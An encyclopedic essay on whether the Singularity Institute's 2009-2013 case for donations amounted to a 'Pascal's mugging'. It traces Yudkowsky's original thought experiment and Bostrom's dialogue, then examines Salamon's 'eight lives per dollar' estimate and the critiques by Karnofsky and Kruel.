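# The charge that early AI risk fundraising was a Pascal's mugging

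## Expected value, Pascal's mugging and the Singularity Institute

The Singularity Institute was a small American charity that raised money to prevent a catastrophe caused by advanced artificial intelligence. Between 2009 and 2013, critics charged that its case for donations was a "Pascal's mugging," an argument that makes a tiny chance of success look worth paying for by multiplying it by an enormous stake. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the institute's co-founders, had coined the phrase in 2007 for a puzzle about how an ideally rational machine should handle very small probabilities. He denied that the institute's case rested on small probabilities.

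### The institute and its donors

Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins on 27 July 2000, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. "Singularity" is the futurists' word for the point at which machines overtake human intelligence. The founders wrote on the institute's early tax forms that its purpose was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". "Friendly", with a capital, was a technical term meaning that the AI's goals would stay compatible with human interests, even after it rewrote its own code. When staff explained the research to an outsider in 2011, they said one of the main problems was how a machine could keep revising its own program without its ultimate aim changing.

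The concern about danger came slightly later than the ambition. In the early 2000s, Yudkowsky concluded that a superintelligent machine would not necessarily follow human morality. From then on, the institute presented its work as a defence against existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. By 2010 its mission statement included a promise to "improve the probability of humanity surviving future technological advances". Much of its work in these years was writing and persuasion. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that later funded the institute, describes public essays, efforts to influence intellectuals and a yearly conference.

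That conference was the Singularity Summit, which the institute first held at Stanford in May 2006 with the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel. It ran the event every year until October 2012, in the San Francisco Bay Area or New York. The organisers began charging admission in 2008, and by 2010 the event made a small surplus. The summit brought the institute press coverage and an audience of possible supporters, but it did not pay for the research.

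Private donors funded the Singularity Institute, and few of them gave large sums. Thiel matched other people's gifts up to $100,000 in the winter of 2005–06. In 2007 he, Brian Cartmell and Robert Zahra together gave about $323,000. These figures come from *SIAI* (2011), an examination of the institute's tax filings by an outsider who had expected a broad base of small donations but found heavy reliance on major donors. In February 2011 the staff told Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, that they spent about $500,000 a year and had taken in between $500,000 and $700,000 over the past year (Karnofsky 2011). Thiel had given $250,000 of that income, between a third and a half of the total.

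At the end of 2012 the institute sold the Summit to Singularity University and agreed to change its name so that people would stop confusing the two. It became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in January 2013 (MIRI 2013).

### Expected value and Pascal's Wager

The standard way for a donor to compare a project that may not work with one that will is to calculate the expected value of each. The donor multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results.

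Suppose a donor has $1,000 to give. One clinic would certainly cure ten people with the money. A second group is testing a new treatment that has a one in five chance of curing 100 people and would otherwise cure nobody. The expected value of the second gift is (0.2 × 100) + (0.8 × 0) = 20 cures, against ten for the first. The 20 is an average over many such gifts, since any single gift would cure either 100 people or nobody. Still, on the usual theory, a donor who cares only about the number of cures should choose the second gift. Hájek and Jackson's *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations* states the theory in terms of "utility", a number for how much the person choosing values an outcome. Rationality, on this theory, requires choosing the option with the highest expected utility.

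If the second project instead had one chance in a million of curing a billion people, it would have 1,000 expected cures, a hundred times as many as the clinic. A donor who chose it on that basis would almost certainly cure no one. The formula has no threshold below which a chance is too small to act on, and both Pascal's Wager and Pascal's mugging depend on this.

Blaise Pascal's argument, from his unfinished 17th-century notes, applies the same calculation to belief in God. If God exists, wagering for him brings eternal happiness, which Pascal treats as infinite in value. Every other outcome has a finite value.

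| | God exists | God does not exist | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wager for God | infinite | finite | infinite |
| Wager against God | finite | finite | finite |

Infinity multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinity, so anyone who thinks God might exist should wager for him, however unlikely they think that is.

The best-known objection is that the table leaves out other possible gods. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager* recounts, Denis Diderot remarked in 1746 that an imam could reason the same way. In 1966 James Cargile generalised the point by imagining, for every real number, a god who likes contemplating that number above all else. If each of these gods rewards his own followers infinitely, every wager has the same infinite expected value and the calculation no longer favours any of them. Some defenders answer that people should then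 break the tie by choosing the more probable god, but the Wager itself does not contain that rule.

An infinite reward causes a further difficulty. Someone who tosses a coin to decide whether to wager for God also has an infinite expected value, since half of infinity is infinity, and the same holds for someone who leaves the decision to a lottery ticket. Hájek and Jackson show that a large finite reward can dominate the calculation just as well, so infinity is not the whole source of the puzzle, as these results might suggest. Pascal's readers are finite in number, so among those who give God any chance at all, there is a smallest probability that anyone gives. If the most sceptical of them says one in a trillion, a reward worth comfortably more than a trillion times what he gives up by wagering is enough to win him over.

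### Yudkowsky's mugger

Yudkowsky built his problem on finite numbers of this kind and published it in October 2007 on Robin Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias. *Pascal's Mugging* (Yudkowsky 2007) begins with a method for assigning probabilities and then introduces the mugger.

The method is Solomonoff induction, a mathematical version of Occam's razor, the advice to prefer simple explanations. It treats each hypothesis as a computer program and halves the program's starting probability for every bit of its length, so ten extra bits make a hypothesis about a thousand times less likely. The penalty depends only on length, even if the program would run for longer than the age of the universe or need more memory than there are atoms to store it in. Yudkowsky worried that a short program can describe an enormous number of people.

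To show how enormous, he used a notation named after the computer scientist Donald Knuth, with a caret standing for Knuth's upward arrow:

- 3^3 is an ordinary power, 3 × 3 × 3 = 27.
- 3^^3 is 3 to the power of 3^3, or 3 to the 27th, which comes to 7,625,597,484,987.
- 3^^^3 is a tower of threes, each the exponent of the one below, 7,625,597,484,987 storeys high.
- 3^^^^3 needs a series in which each number gives the height of the next tower: 3, then 3^^3, then 3^^^3, and so on. The number at position 3^^^3 in that series is 3^^^^3.

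A tower of exponents made of only four threes has about 3.6 trillion digits, while the number of atoms in the known universe, which Yudkowsky puts at 10 to the 80th, has 81 digits.

A stranger asks for five dollars and threatens that, if refused, he will use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" (the simulated world of the film) to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people. Yudkowsky grants that this is very unlikely. For the threat to be real, our world would have to be a computer simulation, the computer outside it would need room for calculations of any finite size, and the stranger would need a working connection to whoever runs it. Each condition lengthens the program needed to describe the hypothesis, and the probability of the hypothesis falls exponentially with that length.

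The probability does not fall nearly far enough to offset the number of victims. Yudkowsky asks the reader to imagine a decimal point followed by as many zeros as the Bible is long, and then a 1. If that is about five million zeros, multiplying by the fraction takes about five million digits off a number. A tower of four threes has 3.6 trillion digits, and 3^^^^3 is so much larger that the multiplication leaves it practically unchanged. Becoming more sceptical each time the stranger raises his figure does not help either. Another caret adds a few bits to the description, each of which only halves the probability, while the number of victims grows incomparably more. The expected harm of refusing therefore rises with every increase in the threat, and handing over five dollars to avoid it looks worthwhile.

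The many-gods objection is weaker here than it was against Pascal. Readers raised it in the comments under the post by imagining a second stranger who kills the same number of people if the money *is* paid. The objection works against Pascal because all the infinities are the same size. With finite stakes, it works only if the two possibilities are *exactly* equally likely, and one commenter replied that people keep their word more often than chance. If the probabilities differed by even one part in a googol (a 1 followed by a hundred zeros), the difference would be enough to settle the decision. Another commenter doubted that anything we know about people applies to a being who claims to come from outside the universe. That doubt seems fair, but it does not show that the two probabilities are exactly equal.

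Yudkowsky's example was about an AI built to reason by some workable approximation of Solomonoff induction. His post contains no charity and no appeal for funds. A person would dismiss the mugger as "a philosopher out for a fast buck" and keep planning around what will probably happen, but a program can only follow its rules. If those rules told it to multiply probabilities by payoffs, anyone who named a large enough number could control everything it did, and the actual Earth would count for nothing in its calculations. Yudkowsky hoped to help build a safe superintelligence, so he wanted to find this design fault early.

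Yudkowsky wrote that he would "sooner question my grasp of 'rationality'" than hand over the money on the strength of the argument. He could not say which rule justified the refusal, and he criticised the candidates he thought of. He suggested that he might be ignoring all probabilities below a certain size, or might have an instinct against arguments that anybody could make to anybody. He also considered lowering the probability of hypotheses that need a great deal of computing, but called this a hack. It defeats the mugger's argument, but it would equally favour the idea that the galaxies are small lights on a painted backdrop, since a backdrop takes less computing than galaxies do. According to Wikipedia's *Pascal's mugging*, Hanson commented on the post and proposed what later writers call the leverage penalty, a low starting probability for any claim that one person can affect a vast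 number of others. Yudkowsky had discussed the problem with three colleagues in the summer of 2006 without finding a satisfactory answer, and he ended the post by leaving the problem to any analytic philosophers who might be reading.

### Bostrom's dialogue

The philosopher Nick Bostrom took up the problem in *Pascal's mugging* (2009), a three-page dialogue in the journal *Analysis*. He credited Yudkowsky with the name but left out the exotic numbers and the theory of programs. In the dialogue, a mugger has forgotten to bring a gun, so he offers to pay Pascal a multiple of his wallet's contents tomorrow if Pascal hands it over now.

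Pascal puts the chance that the mugger keeps his promise at one in a thousand. The mugger then offers 2,000 times the 10 livres in Pascal's wallet. Pascal can sensibly answer that a man who might possibly come back with 100 livres is much less likely to come back with 20,000, which he probably does not own. As long as the mugger offers money, Pascal can doubt him more as the offer grows.

The mugger then says he has magical powers and offers Pascal happy days of life instead of money. He can grant any finite number of them. Pascal has already agreed that he values happy days without any upper limit, that 2,000 of them are worth exactly twice as much as 1,000, and that he is not averse to risk and does not discount the future. He gives one chance in a quadrillion that the powers are real, and one in 10 quadrillion that the mugger has them and will keep his promise. The 10 livres in his wallet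 are worth one happy day to him. A promise of 10 quadrillion happy days would have an expected value of one day, so the deal would break even. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion, which raises the expected value to 100 days. Pascal can see no flaw in the mathematics and hands over his wallet. When he wonders whether he has become confused about infinity, the mugger assures him that his powers are "strictly finite".

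The restatement makes clear that Pascal commits to a probability before the mugger chooses a reward to suit it. The philosopher Peter Baumann replied that Pascal should have let his belief fall as the promise grew, just as he did with the livres. *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem*, a 2010 post on the forum LessWrong, rejects this because the same magic would produce any amount, so only the probability of the magic matters. This seems too quick. Even if the magic takes no effort, Pascal also has to judge whether the man will keep his word, and a stranger who promises whatever amount makes the calculation favour him has given some evidence that he won't.

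In February 2011 the charity evaluator Karnofsky told the institute's staff that some people had urged him to support their project even if its probability of success was infinitesimal. He rejected that argument, saying "I see that as a Pascal's Mugging", and linked to Yudkowsky's post in the published notes. The staff replied that they did not use the argument themselves, though others might use it on their behalf. Yudkowsky, whose research the funding would have supported, was a co-founder and research fellow of the institute. His salary of about $80,000 a year was the highest that the staff listed for Karnofsky. He had coined the term a little over three years earlier to name a fault in a formula, and had said that he would keep his five dollars and asked for help in finding the repair. He had never recommended the mugger's reasoning to anyone.

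## What the appeals claimed: eight lives per dollar and similar estimates

Yudkowsky's colleagues did use expected values when they asked for money. The best-known calculation came from Anna Salamon, a recent addition to the institute's research staff, who told an audience in October 2009 that $100 of funding would save about 800 lives, or eight lives per dollar. Although the result sounds like a mugger's offer, the four probabilities behind it were all between 30% and 80%, and the lives were those of people already alive.

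### Salamon's calculation

Salamon gave the first and last talks at the 2009 Singularity Summit in New York, where Orban (2009), in *Singularity Summit 2009*, put the attendance at over 800. In her opening talk, *Shaping the intelligence explosion*, she argued that a machine much smarter than people would rearrange its surroundings to suit its goals, and that most goals would be better served by using our atoms for something other than keeping us alive. Such a machine would probably destroy people along the way unless its designers built it specifically to preserve them. She argued that a machine with the right goals could instead protect humanity from extinction. She called designing one "a tall order" but thought researchers could make gradual progress.

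The closing talk, "How much it matters to know what matters: A back of the envelope calculation", put numbers on this. The New Atlantis (2009), whose blogger was reporting from the hall, describes a long introduction on why people should write down estimates before choosing what to do with their lives. Salamon then went quickly through her figures. The LessWrong post *Back of the envelope calculations around the singularity* lists the four probabilities she multiplied:

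| Factor | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Someone eventually builds AI, before humanity dies of something else | 80% | 80% |
| AI without safeguards kills us | 80% | 64% |
| We manage to build safeguards | 40% | 26% |
| Current work is what saves us | 30% | about 7% |

The first two factors give a 64% chance of a catastrophe if nobody builds safeguards. Multiplying by the third leaves the 26% of futures in which safeguards would prevent that catastrophe. The fourth factor is 30%, the share of those futures in which the safeguards depend on current work, because in the rest somebody would have found them later anyway. The product is 7.7%, which Salamon gave as 7%.

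The New Atlantis's blogger mistook the 7% for the risk from AI, writing "I guess she means a 7 percent chance of the world ending." The 7% was Salamon's estimate of the chance that work already under way would prevent a catastrophe. Her probability of catastrophe was about nine times higher. A critic who wants to support the Pascal's mugging charge by showing that the chance of success is tiny therefore has to dispute the 7%, or the share of it attributable to one gift.

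Multiplying 7% by about 7 billion people gives 490 million expected lives. Salamon divided these lives among the time and money going into the problem and showed the result on a slide. According to a transcript that a commenter later quoted under a fundraising appeal by the Singularity Institute (2011), she told the audience that half a day of a person's time corresponded to about 800 lives, then added, "Per $100 of funding, also something like 800 lives."

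Eight lives per dollar implies that Salamon spread the 490 million lives over about $61 million. That would pay about 1,200 people for a year at $100 per half-day. The institute was spending about $500,000 a year in early 2011, so $61 million would have funded it for more than a century at that rate. If Salamon divided this simply, "current work" must have meant a far larger effort than one year at the institute. Crediting the whole 7% to a single year's budget would have given almost 1,000 lives per dollar.

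GiveWell estimated in 2009 that VillageReach, a global health charity, would save lives for under $1,000 each. Salamon's figure is 12.5 cents per life, about 8,000 times cheaper. A sceptic who accepted her division would have to cut each of her four probabilities by a factor of more than nine, to roughly 8%, 8%, 4% and 3%, to make the two charities equally cost-effective. The chance that current work saves humanity would then be about one in 100,000. So Salamon's conclusion could hold even if her probabilities were much too high. It was more vulnerable to a mistake about the denominator, the amount of work and money that the 7% should be divided by, because that amount can't be worked out from the four probabilities.

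The formula also leaves out the possibility that the work does harm. *Back of the envelope calculations around the singularity* raises this problem using Salamon's numbers. It gives a 20% chance that intelligence is a clean concept, which researchers could reason about mathematically, and a 60% chance that it is messy and depends on its surroundings. The clean case keeps Salamon's 7% and contributes 1.4% overall. The messy case has less favourable factors but is more likely, and contributes 1.8%. The author thought the institute was preparing for the clean case while discouraging research on messy AI, including research that might make it safer. A gift to the institute could then help if intelligence is clean and do slight harm if it is messy. One reader replied that most academic research was already on messy AI, so an extra unit of work on clean AI was probably worth more. Neither writer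 quantified the harm.

### How the figure reached donors

According to The New Atlantis, Salamon ended her closing talk by saying that people should think "damn hard" about the Singularity's benefits and risks, and should fund AI research and the Singularity Institute.

Salamon repeated the figure in writing after the summit. A donor with $1,000 asked on LessWrong why he should give it to the institute instead of the SENS Foundation, which funds research against ageing. He had given SENS about six times as much because he thought its work was more likely to pay off first. Salamon answered that the institute was short of money and that $1,000 would buy nearly a month of a junior researcher's time. She listed what similar sums had recently paid for, including conference papers and a summer programme that had brought in 15 people for about $30,000. She wrote that the institute reduced existential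 risk at a rate that she "might very crudely ballpark at 8 expected current lives saved per dollar donated". The eight did not include the much larger number of potential future lives, which she mentioned separately.

Another reader calculated that this was at least 1,500 times better than the best charities on GiveWell's list, and that $150 would save as many lives as Oskar Schindler did. The same reader pointed out that the institute could only succeed or fail completely, whereas ordinary charities do good a little at a time. This makes the comparison awkward, because the 8,000 expected lives that $1,000 saves on Salamon's estimate come from roughly a one in 900,000 chance of saving all 7 billion people.

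The institute's formal appeals were more conventional. Singularity Institute's *The $125,000 Summer Singularity Challenge* (2011) promised that a group of backers would match every donation until 31 August 2011, up to $125,000. It listed the institute's work since the start of 2010, such as seven published research papers, and quoted Thiel's description of the work as "a very leveraged kind of philanthropy". The appeal gave no number of lives per dollar, but its plans for the coming year included "well-researched documents making the case for existential risk reduction as optimal philanthropy".

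A donor who added $2,000 to his usual gift welcomed this matching campaign as a follow-up to the success of the previous one. But in another 2011 thread, a commenter complained that technical papers promised in the previous year's drive had still not appeared.

Matching also complicates any figure for lives per dollar. If the backers would give only when others did, each outside dollar brings in a second one and saves twice as many expected lives. If they would have given anyway, the match adds nothing. A commenter raised this doubt, and one of the backers replied with what he called a "totally non-binding" plan for his $1,100. He would donate all of it if the campaign met its target. If the campaign raised only 80%, he would donate 80% and spend the rest on a party. So at least one backer's match probably did depend on what others gave.

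Salamon's estimate came up in the comments below the appeal. Responding to a doubter, Rain, who had just donated the $5,100 in his bank account, cited her talk as "estimating 8 lives saved per dollar donated to SingInst". He added that the staff had planned an academic paper on the subject but had not finished it. Peter Wildeford, another reader, called eight lives per dollar "an awful, awful lot" and said he would give his money to the institute if the claim was true. The first person to reply to Rain said that a back-of-the-envelope calculation with a result like that was probably wrong.

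A commenter called steven0461 then restated the figure as a probability. Eight lives out of about 7 billion is roughly one in a billion, so each dollar would have to remove about a one-in-a-billion chance of human extinction. If matching and diminishing returns are ignored, doubling the institute's budget for a year would remove about a 1-in-2,000 chance of extinction. This is less than 1% of the 7% that Salamon credited to current work, and less than a thousandth of the 64% risk she estimated. He thought this did not sound "obviously crazy", but it was more than he would credit to an organisation merely for claiming to reduce the risk.

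The restatement makes the claim easier to judge, since a reader can form some opinion about whether a year of a research group's work has a one in 2,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe. It also shows why two people could describe the same estimate so differently. The estimate gives a chance of one in a billion for a small gift and one in 2,000 for a much larger one, and only the first sounds like a Pascal's mugging.

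Michael Vassar, the institute's president, replied that the figure was in line with his own estimates and that no credible way of estimating could produce an answer ten or more times lower. This was a stronger claim than Salamon's, since she had told her audience that the answer might be ten times lower if AI developed gradually. Vassar was also raising money for the institute, so his agreement was hardly independent. Jacob Steinhardt, who hoped to become an AI researcher, doubted in the same thread that the institute's programme would succeed in time.

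Another participant in the thread noted that the calculation used the world's population, not the far larger number of people who might live in the future, which Bostrom had tried to estimate. Unlike the mugger, who can raise his offer whenever Pascal becomes more doubtful, Salamon could not go above 7 billion without changing what she was counting. On her figures, a gift with a one-in-a-trillion chance of preventing extinction would have saved less than a hundredth of a life.

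### The "Safety Culture" model

Two or so participants at a Rationality Minicamp, a training event that the institute listed among its achievements in the 2011 appeal, drafted another estimate. *Safety Culture and the Marginal Effect of a Dollar* presents their model, which assumes that one AI researcher, chosen at random from the whole field, will have the insight that makes a powerful AI possible, and that humanity survives if and only if that researcher takes safety seriously. The way to reduce the risk is therefore to persuade as many researchers as possible to take safety seriously, and the model assumes that good papers in the right journals would do this.

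The calculation has four steps:

1. The risk from AI is 10%, and 100 good papers would persuade the 30% of researchers who are careless now but open to argument. Together the papers would reduce the risk by 0.1 × 0.3 = 3 percentage points.
2. Each paper costs about $100,000, the price of employing a graduate student for a year, so 100 papers cost $10 million.
3. Dividing 0.03 by 10 million gives a reduction of 3 × 10^-9, or three in a billion, for each dollar.
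4. Multiplying by 7 billion people gives 21 expected lives per dollar.

The post's last step gives "a little over two" lives per dollar, which is ten times too low. Even this figure made its author "instantly suspicious of the model". The author reckoned that AI safety would remain an extraordinary bargain unless some overlooked problem shrank the estimate by a factor of 1,000, and could not find one. At two lives per dollar, that reduction would raise the cost of saving a life to almost $500. With the arithmetic corrected, it would raise the cost to only about $48, so the estimate would have to shrink by a factor of about 10,000 for the cost to reach almost $500.

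Yudkowsky argued that persuading researchers to care about safety would not be enough. A safe AI might need a completely different design, and a researcher who cared about safety might not be good enough to produce one. If he were persuaded to give up his project, the next researcher would soon reach the same point, and then the one after that. Yudkowsky therefore thought academic persuasion would gain only a little time. He would have put nearly all his own effort into publicity and academia if he had thought concern was enough.

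 Others replied that he was underrating the benefit, because academics who took the problem seriously might also start working on it.

Another objection was that careless projects have an advantage. Safety work takes time, and competing companies or armies may skip it, so the first team to succeed is more likely to be reckless than one picked at random. The commenter who made this point thought that similar assumptions also exaggerated the institute's own chances of building a safe AI with a small team. Another reader gathered from the discussion that the estimate might be at least 100 times too high. Dividing the corrected 21 lives by 100 gives about 0.2 lives per dollar, or $5 per life. That would still be cheap, but Yudkowsky's objection could justify a much larger reduction if the researchers who are persuaded only delay the catastrophe.

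One commenter stressed that the model was not the institute's and that nobody had taught it at the camp. The model also supports Salamon's figure less than the closeness of 21 to eight might suggest. She started from a 64% risk, while the model started from 10%. The results are close because the model assumes that $10 million would remove 30% of the danger, whereas simply dividing Salamon's figures implies that about $61 million would remove 11%.

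### A billion billion lives per dollar

One estimate from this period did combine a tiny probability with a huge number of lives. During a 2010 argument on LessWrong about the institute's accountability to donors, a commenter claimed that giving $1 a year would save an expected 10^18 (a billion billion) lives. The claim seems to have come from a user called Larks, since another participant credited him with its assumption that the probability of artificial general intelligence (a machine with abilities as broad as a person's) was one in a billion. At that probability, a dollar could save 10^18 expected lives only if at least 10^27 lives were at stake, which is more than 100 million billion times the number of people alive in 2010.

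An opponent called this "just Pascal's mugging again" and said that anyone who makes up the numbers can get whatever answer he likes. The defence was that the numbers were deliberately much less favourable than what the person using them believed. This answers the complaint about the probability, but the opponent also objected that the calculation gave a life 100 generations from now the same weight as a life today. He added that it counted people who would otherwise never exist as lives "saved", and ignored the cost of settling the universe with them.

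Opponents of the estimate cannot refute it by discounting the future at an ordinary rate. A defender of the estimate supposed that all the lives lay 300 years ahead and discounted them by 5% a year, which divides their value by about 2.3 million. That still leaves more than 400 billion lives per dollar, about 60 times the world's population. Reducing the figure to Salamon's eight lives per dollar would require a discount rate of about 14% a year. The objection about people who would never exist is more serious, because accepting it would remove nearly all the lives from the calculation, though it would not change Salamon's estimate.

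The 10^18 figure fits the critics' description much better than hers. But it came from a comment thread, and the institute's 2011 appeal contains no comparable figure.

### The dispute over Kruel's quotation

In September 2013 Alexander Kruel, a persistent critic of the institute, published on his blog a list of numbers associated with it. One entry, which used the institute's new name, read "8 lives saved per dollar donated to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute", followed by Salamon's name. Defenders on LessWrong accused Kruel of misrepresenting her, and the dispute depended on what she had said four years earlier.

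One defender argued that Salamon's estimate was for work towards a good outcome from AI in general, not for gifts to the institute, which was pursuing only one way of achieving that outcome. The denominator of $61 million gives this some support, since it was far more than the institute spent. But Salamon had ended the same talk by asking people to fund the institute, and her written reply to the donor with $1,000 applied the estimate directly to donations there. Kruel's line was a paraphrase set out like a quotation, but it stated her claim accurately, and Rain, who was on the institute's side, had summarised the talk in almost the same words.

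The complaint about missing context was fairer, because Kruel's entry left out Salamon's caveats and advice. Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the institute, pointed out that she had told the audience "Don't trust this calculation too much" and had warned of simplifications and estimated figures. She advised them to write down a rough number and, if the stakes looked high, to calculate again more carefully.

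Muehlhauser also quoted what Salamon said next. She told the audience that she had discussed the estimate with many people and that "the bargain seems robust". Even if AI developed gradually and the answer fell by a factor of ten, she said, a little money or time would still do an unprecedented amount of good. Muehlhauser said that he "definitely" disagreed and did not think the estimate was anywhere near that robust. The exchange was part of a wider discussion of overconfident claims about charity, which included the philosopher Peter Singer's statement in 2009 that $200 could save a life. Researchers could check Singer's figure against the results of health programmes and correct it within a few years, but nobody could check Salamon's estimate that way.

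A critic asked whether the institute had ever retracted the estimate. Muehlhauser answered that the institute had no official positions on such questions and that its staff held their own opinions. Salamon agreed with him. She said the issue now seemed more complicated to her than it had in 2009, and she would no longer call any particular calculation robust. Her estimate of what a donation could do about AI risk was "lower (though still high)".

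## Two versions of the accusation: chances too small and chances no one can estimate

Critics used "Pascal's mugging" for two different complaints about the Singularity Institute. Some objected that its supporters used the size of the stakes to justify asking for money on a tiny chance of success. Others objected that nobody could estimate the chance, so there was nothing sensible to multiply the stakes by. Salamon's figure of 7% would answer the first complaint only for people who thought she had some way of knowing the chance, which the second complaint denies.

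### Giving on any chance at all

The argument that critics accused the institute's supporters of making has three premises and a conclusion:

1. If AI destroys humanity, the loss will be vast.
2. There is some chance, however small, that a gift to the Singularity Institute will prevent this.
3. With stakes this large, any chance above zero is worth more than whatever else the gift could do.
4. So people should give to the institute.

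Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, listed "even an infinitesimal chance that it is right" as a common argument for giving to the institute. Supporters had told him that its goal was so important that it would be a good investment "even at a tiny probability of success", even if its arguments were weak and its staff less capable than one would like. He called this a form of Pascal's mugging and referred readers to two earlier posts for his reasons. He added that the most prominent people associated with the institute tended to reject the argument too, and cited Vassar and Yudkowsky. The passage is a few short paragraphs in a very long critique, most of which argues that the institute's approach to AI was dangerous and that the organisation was weak.

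It is hard to find anyone who made the argument this baldly in writing. One donor, who had covered more than 3% of the institute's operating costs in 2010, wrote on LessWrong that year that it would very likely fail "in every way". He thought the utility calculations were "staggeringly" in favour of taking the longest view, but he also said that no other group came close to doing the same work. Another commenter, who believed the danger was near, argued that people who didn't should support the work anyway. Since nobody could guarantee that AI was far off, he said, expected utility required people to work as fast as possible, "just in case". Paul Crowley argued more carefully on GiveWell's blog that a donor need not be confident that a gift would reduce the risk, as long as the expected reduction was "non-negligible". The third premise leaves out that condition.

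The third premise is false for any finite stake. GiveWell estimated that VillageReach saved a life for a little under $1,000, so $1,000 given to the institute would need about a one in 7 billion chance of saving 7 billion people to do as much good. If 10^27 lives are at stake, as in the 2010 estimate of a billion billion lives per dollar, the minimum chance falls to one in 10^27, which is still above zero. Only an infinite stake would make the premise true as stated, which would bring back the difficulties of Pascal's Wager.

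The second premise is incomplete, because a gift might also cause the catastrophe. Ian Turner, a reader of GiveWell's blog, asked what would happen if a charity ended life while trying to protect it. Karnofsky thought in 2012 that the institute's work would most likely have no effect, but would increase the risk of extinction if it changed that risk at all. Suppose the work has a one in a million chance of saving 7 billion people and a two in a million chance of killing them. Its expected effect is then a loss of 7,000 lives, and the expected loss grows with the number of lives at stake. Muehlhauser replied that the institute was still considering several approaches to safe AI, including the kind of software that Karnofsky preferred.

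In a follow-up, Karnofsky (2012) traced part of the remaining disagreement to "deep worldview differences" connected with Pascal's mugging. He accepted that the stakes were very large but rejected the claim that reducing existential risk should be a "dominant consideration" for anyone with an impersonal concern for humankind. He also thought the institute should have to compare well with every charity seeking money, not only with others working on AI. He still considered existential risk a promising cause and planned to investigate it further.

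### Karnofsky's narrower definition

Karnofsky had given the phrase a more exact meaning two years earlier, in the comments under GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010). The post described AI as a source of enormous risks and benefits but advised that the institute was not a strong opportunity for donors. In August, Crowley asked whether a charity that helped people alive today could come close to matching one that reduced existential risk even by a relatively small amount. Karnofsky agreed "if taken literally", but saw "an enormous gulf" between this and the conclusion that existential risk charities were the best to support. He had discussed many proposals and was not convinced that any would make a non-negligible contribution to humanity's survival.

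He was also bothered by how "non-contingent" the arguments sounded. He thought they would have been just as persuasive whatever the facts about the world or the people asking for money. Yudkowsky had wondered in 2007 whether a similar suspicion explained his own refusal to pay the mugger.

The philosopher Nick Beckstead thought Karnofsky was objecting to low probabilities, and replied with a comparison to voting. Karnofsky said this was not what he meant. If he were highly confident in the numbers, he would give money to prevent a disaster that had one chance in a billion of killing a billion people. The expected loss in that case is one death, which would be worth roughly $1,000 to avert, based on GiveWell's figure for VillageReach.

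He used the term "Pascal's mugging" for a case in which he had "no sense of an event's probability, other than that it seems very unlikely". In such a case, someone has told him a story "with no serious empirical grounding" that involves a huge loss or gain. He felt he lacked the mental precision to assign a probability low enough to justify refusing, even though paying would be foolish.

His worry makes sense if one tries to name such a probability. Someone who finds a story about 10^27 lives absurd might call it a one in a trillion chance, because a trillion is a very large number. The expected value is then 10^15 lives. Had they said one in 10^30, it would have been a thousandth of a life. Nothing in the evidence favours one answer over the other, and the decision depends entirely on which one comes to mind. On Karnofsky's account, Pascal's mistake in Bostrom's dialogue would be to give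 the mugger a probability at all.

### Whether a lower bound is enough

Beckstead answered that a person can be confident that a probability is above some level without knowing what it is. He did not know how likely the copper market was to do really well in 30 years, but he put the chance at one in a thousand or more. If he would bet at those odds on an event whose probability he knew, he should also be willing to bet at them on copper. He thought people could set minimum probabilities for many existential risks in the same way, at one in a million or one in a thousand. He added that ignoring the risks was also a choice and could be a big mistake.

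A low floor on the probability would be enough. The institute spent about $500,000 a year, which would have saved around 500 lives if given to VillageReach. To match that, a donor who counted only the 7 billion people then alive would have needed to be confident that a year of the institute's work had at least about a one in 14 million chance of preventing their deaths.

Karnofsky wrote that he could not comfortably put the institute's probability of success above any threshold, "Not even 10^-(3^^^^3)", a number he borrowed from Yudkowsky's mugger. He would place it higher only because he felt that his brain could not assign so low a probability to a vaguely defined hypothesis. He accepted that someone confident of a chance above 0.01% should reach a different conclusion. A 0.01% chance of saving 7 billion lives equals 700,000 expected lives, which would cost about $700 million to save through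 VillageReach.

Beckstead and Karnofsky were partly talking about different probabilities. Beckstead set minimum probabilities for the disasters themselves and argued that the mugging comparison would fail if people could reduce those risks even slightly. Karnofsky questioned that condition. He could have agreed that the chance of an AI catastrophe was at least one in a thousand and still had no idea whether this charity would reduce it.

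Still, it is difficult to defend a range of probabilities that starts at zero. *Vague Probabilities vs. Pascal's Wager*, a philosophy paper, discusses an agnostic who gives God's existence a range of probabilities from zero up to some number. Hájek had pointed out that no evidence could bring this person to believe, because the standard rules for learning from evidence never raise a probability of zero. The same would apply to a donor whose range for the institute's success started at zero. Evidence that favoured success a thousand to one would raise the other probabilities in the range but leave the lowest at zero.

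Karnofsky was more open to persuasion than that. In 2012 he named things that would improve his opinion of the institute, such as a useful commercial innovation. Someone who can name such evidence can start to estimate a minimum chance of success. If there is a one in 1,000 chance that the institute produces such an innovation, and a one in 10,000 chance that it succeeds once it has, its overall chance of success is at least one in 10 million. Karnofsky could reasonably reply that the one in 10,000 would be another guess. But his objection would then be that he had not yet formed an opinion, which is a better reason to investigate further than to call the investment foolish.

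### Kruel and Szabo on poor evidence

Alexander Kruel, whose list of quotations later caused the dispute about Salamon, had raised a related complaint in August 2010. In *Should I believe what the SIAI claims?*, posted on LessWrong under the name XiXiDu, he called the institute's case "a castle in the air". He said its conclusions rested on estimates that rested on other estimates, and he could not find data to support them. When a supporter told him that hostile AI was far more likely than Friendly AI, Kruel answered that a Klingon warbird was more likely to overpower the USS Enterprise, a claim people can argue about sensibly without learning anything about the real world.

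Yudkowsky replied that Kruel's probability estimate should already reflect his difficulty in judging the claims, so if he distrusted the reasoning, he should lower the probability and then multiply by the stakes as usual. Yudkowsky attributed the reluctance to do this to ambiguity aversion, a preference for known odds over unknown ones, which can lead to inconsistent choices. In the standard illustration, one urn holds 50 red balls and 50 black, and another holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mixture. Many people prefer to bet on the first urn whether the prize is for drawing red or for drawing black. No estimate of the second mixture justifies both choices, because if the chance of red there is below 50%, the chance of black must be above 50%.

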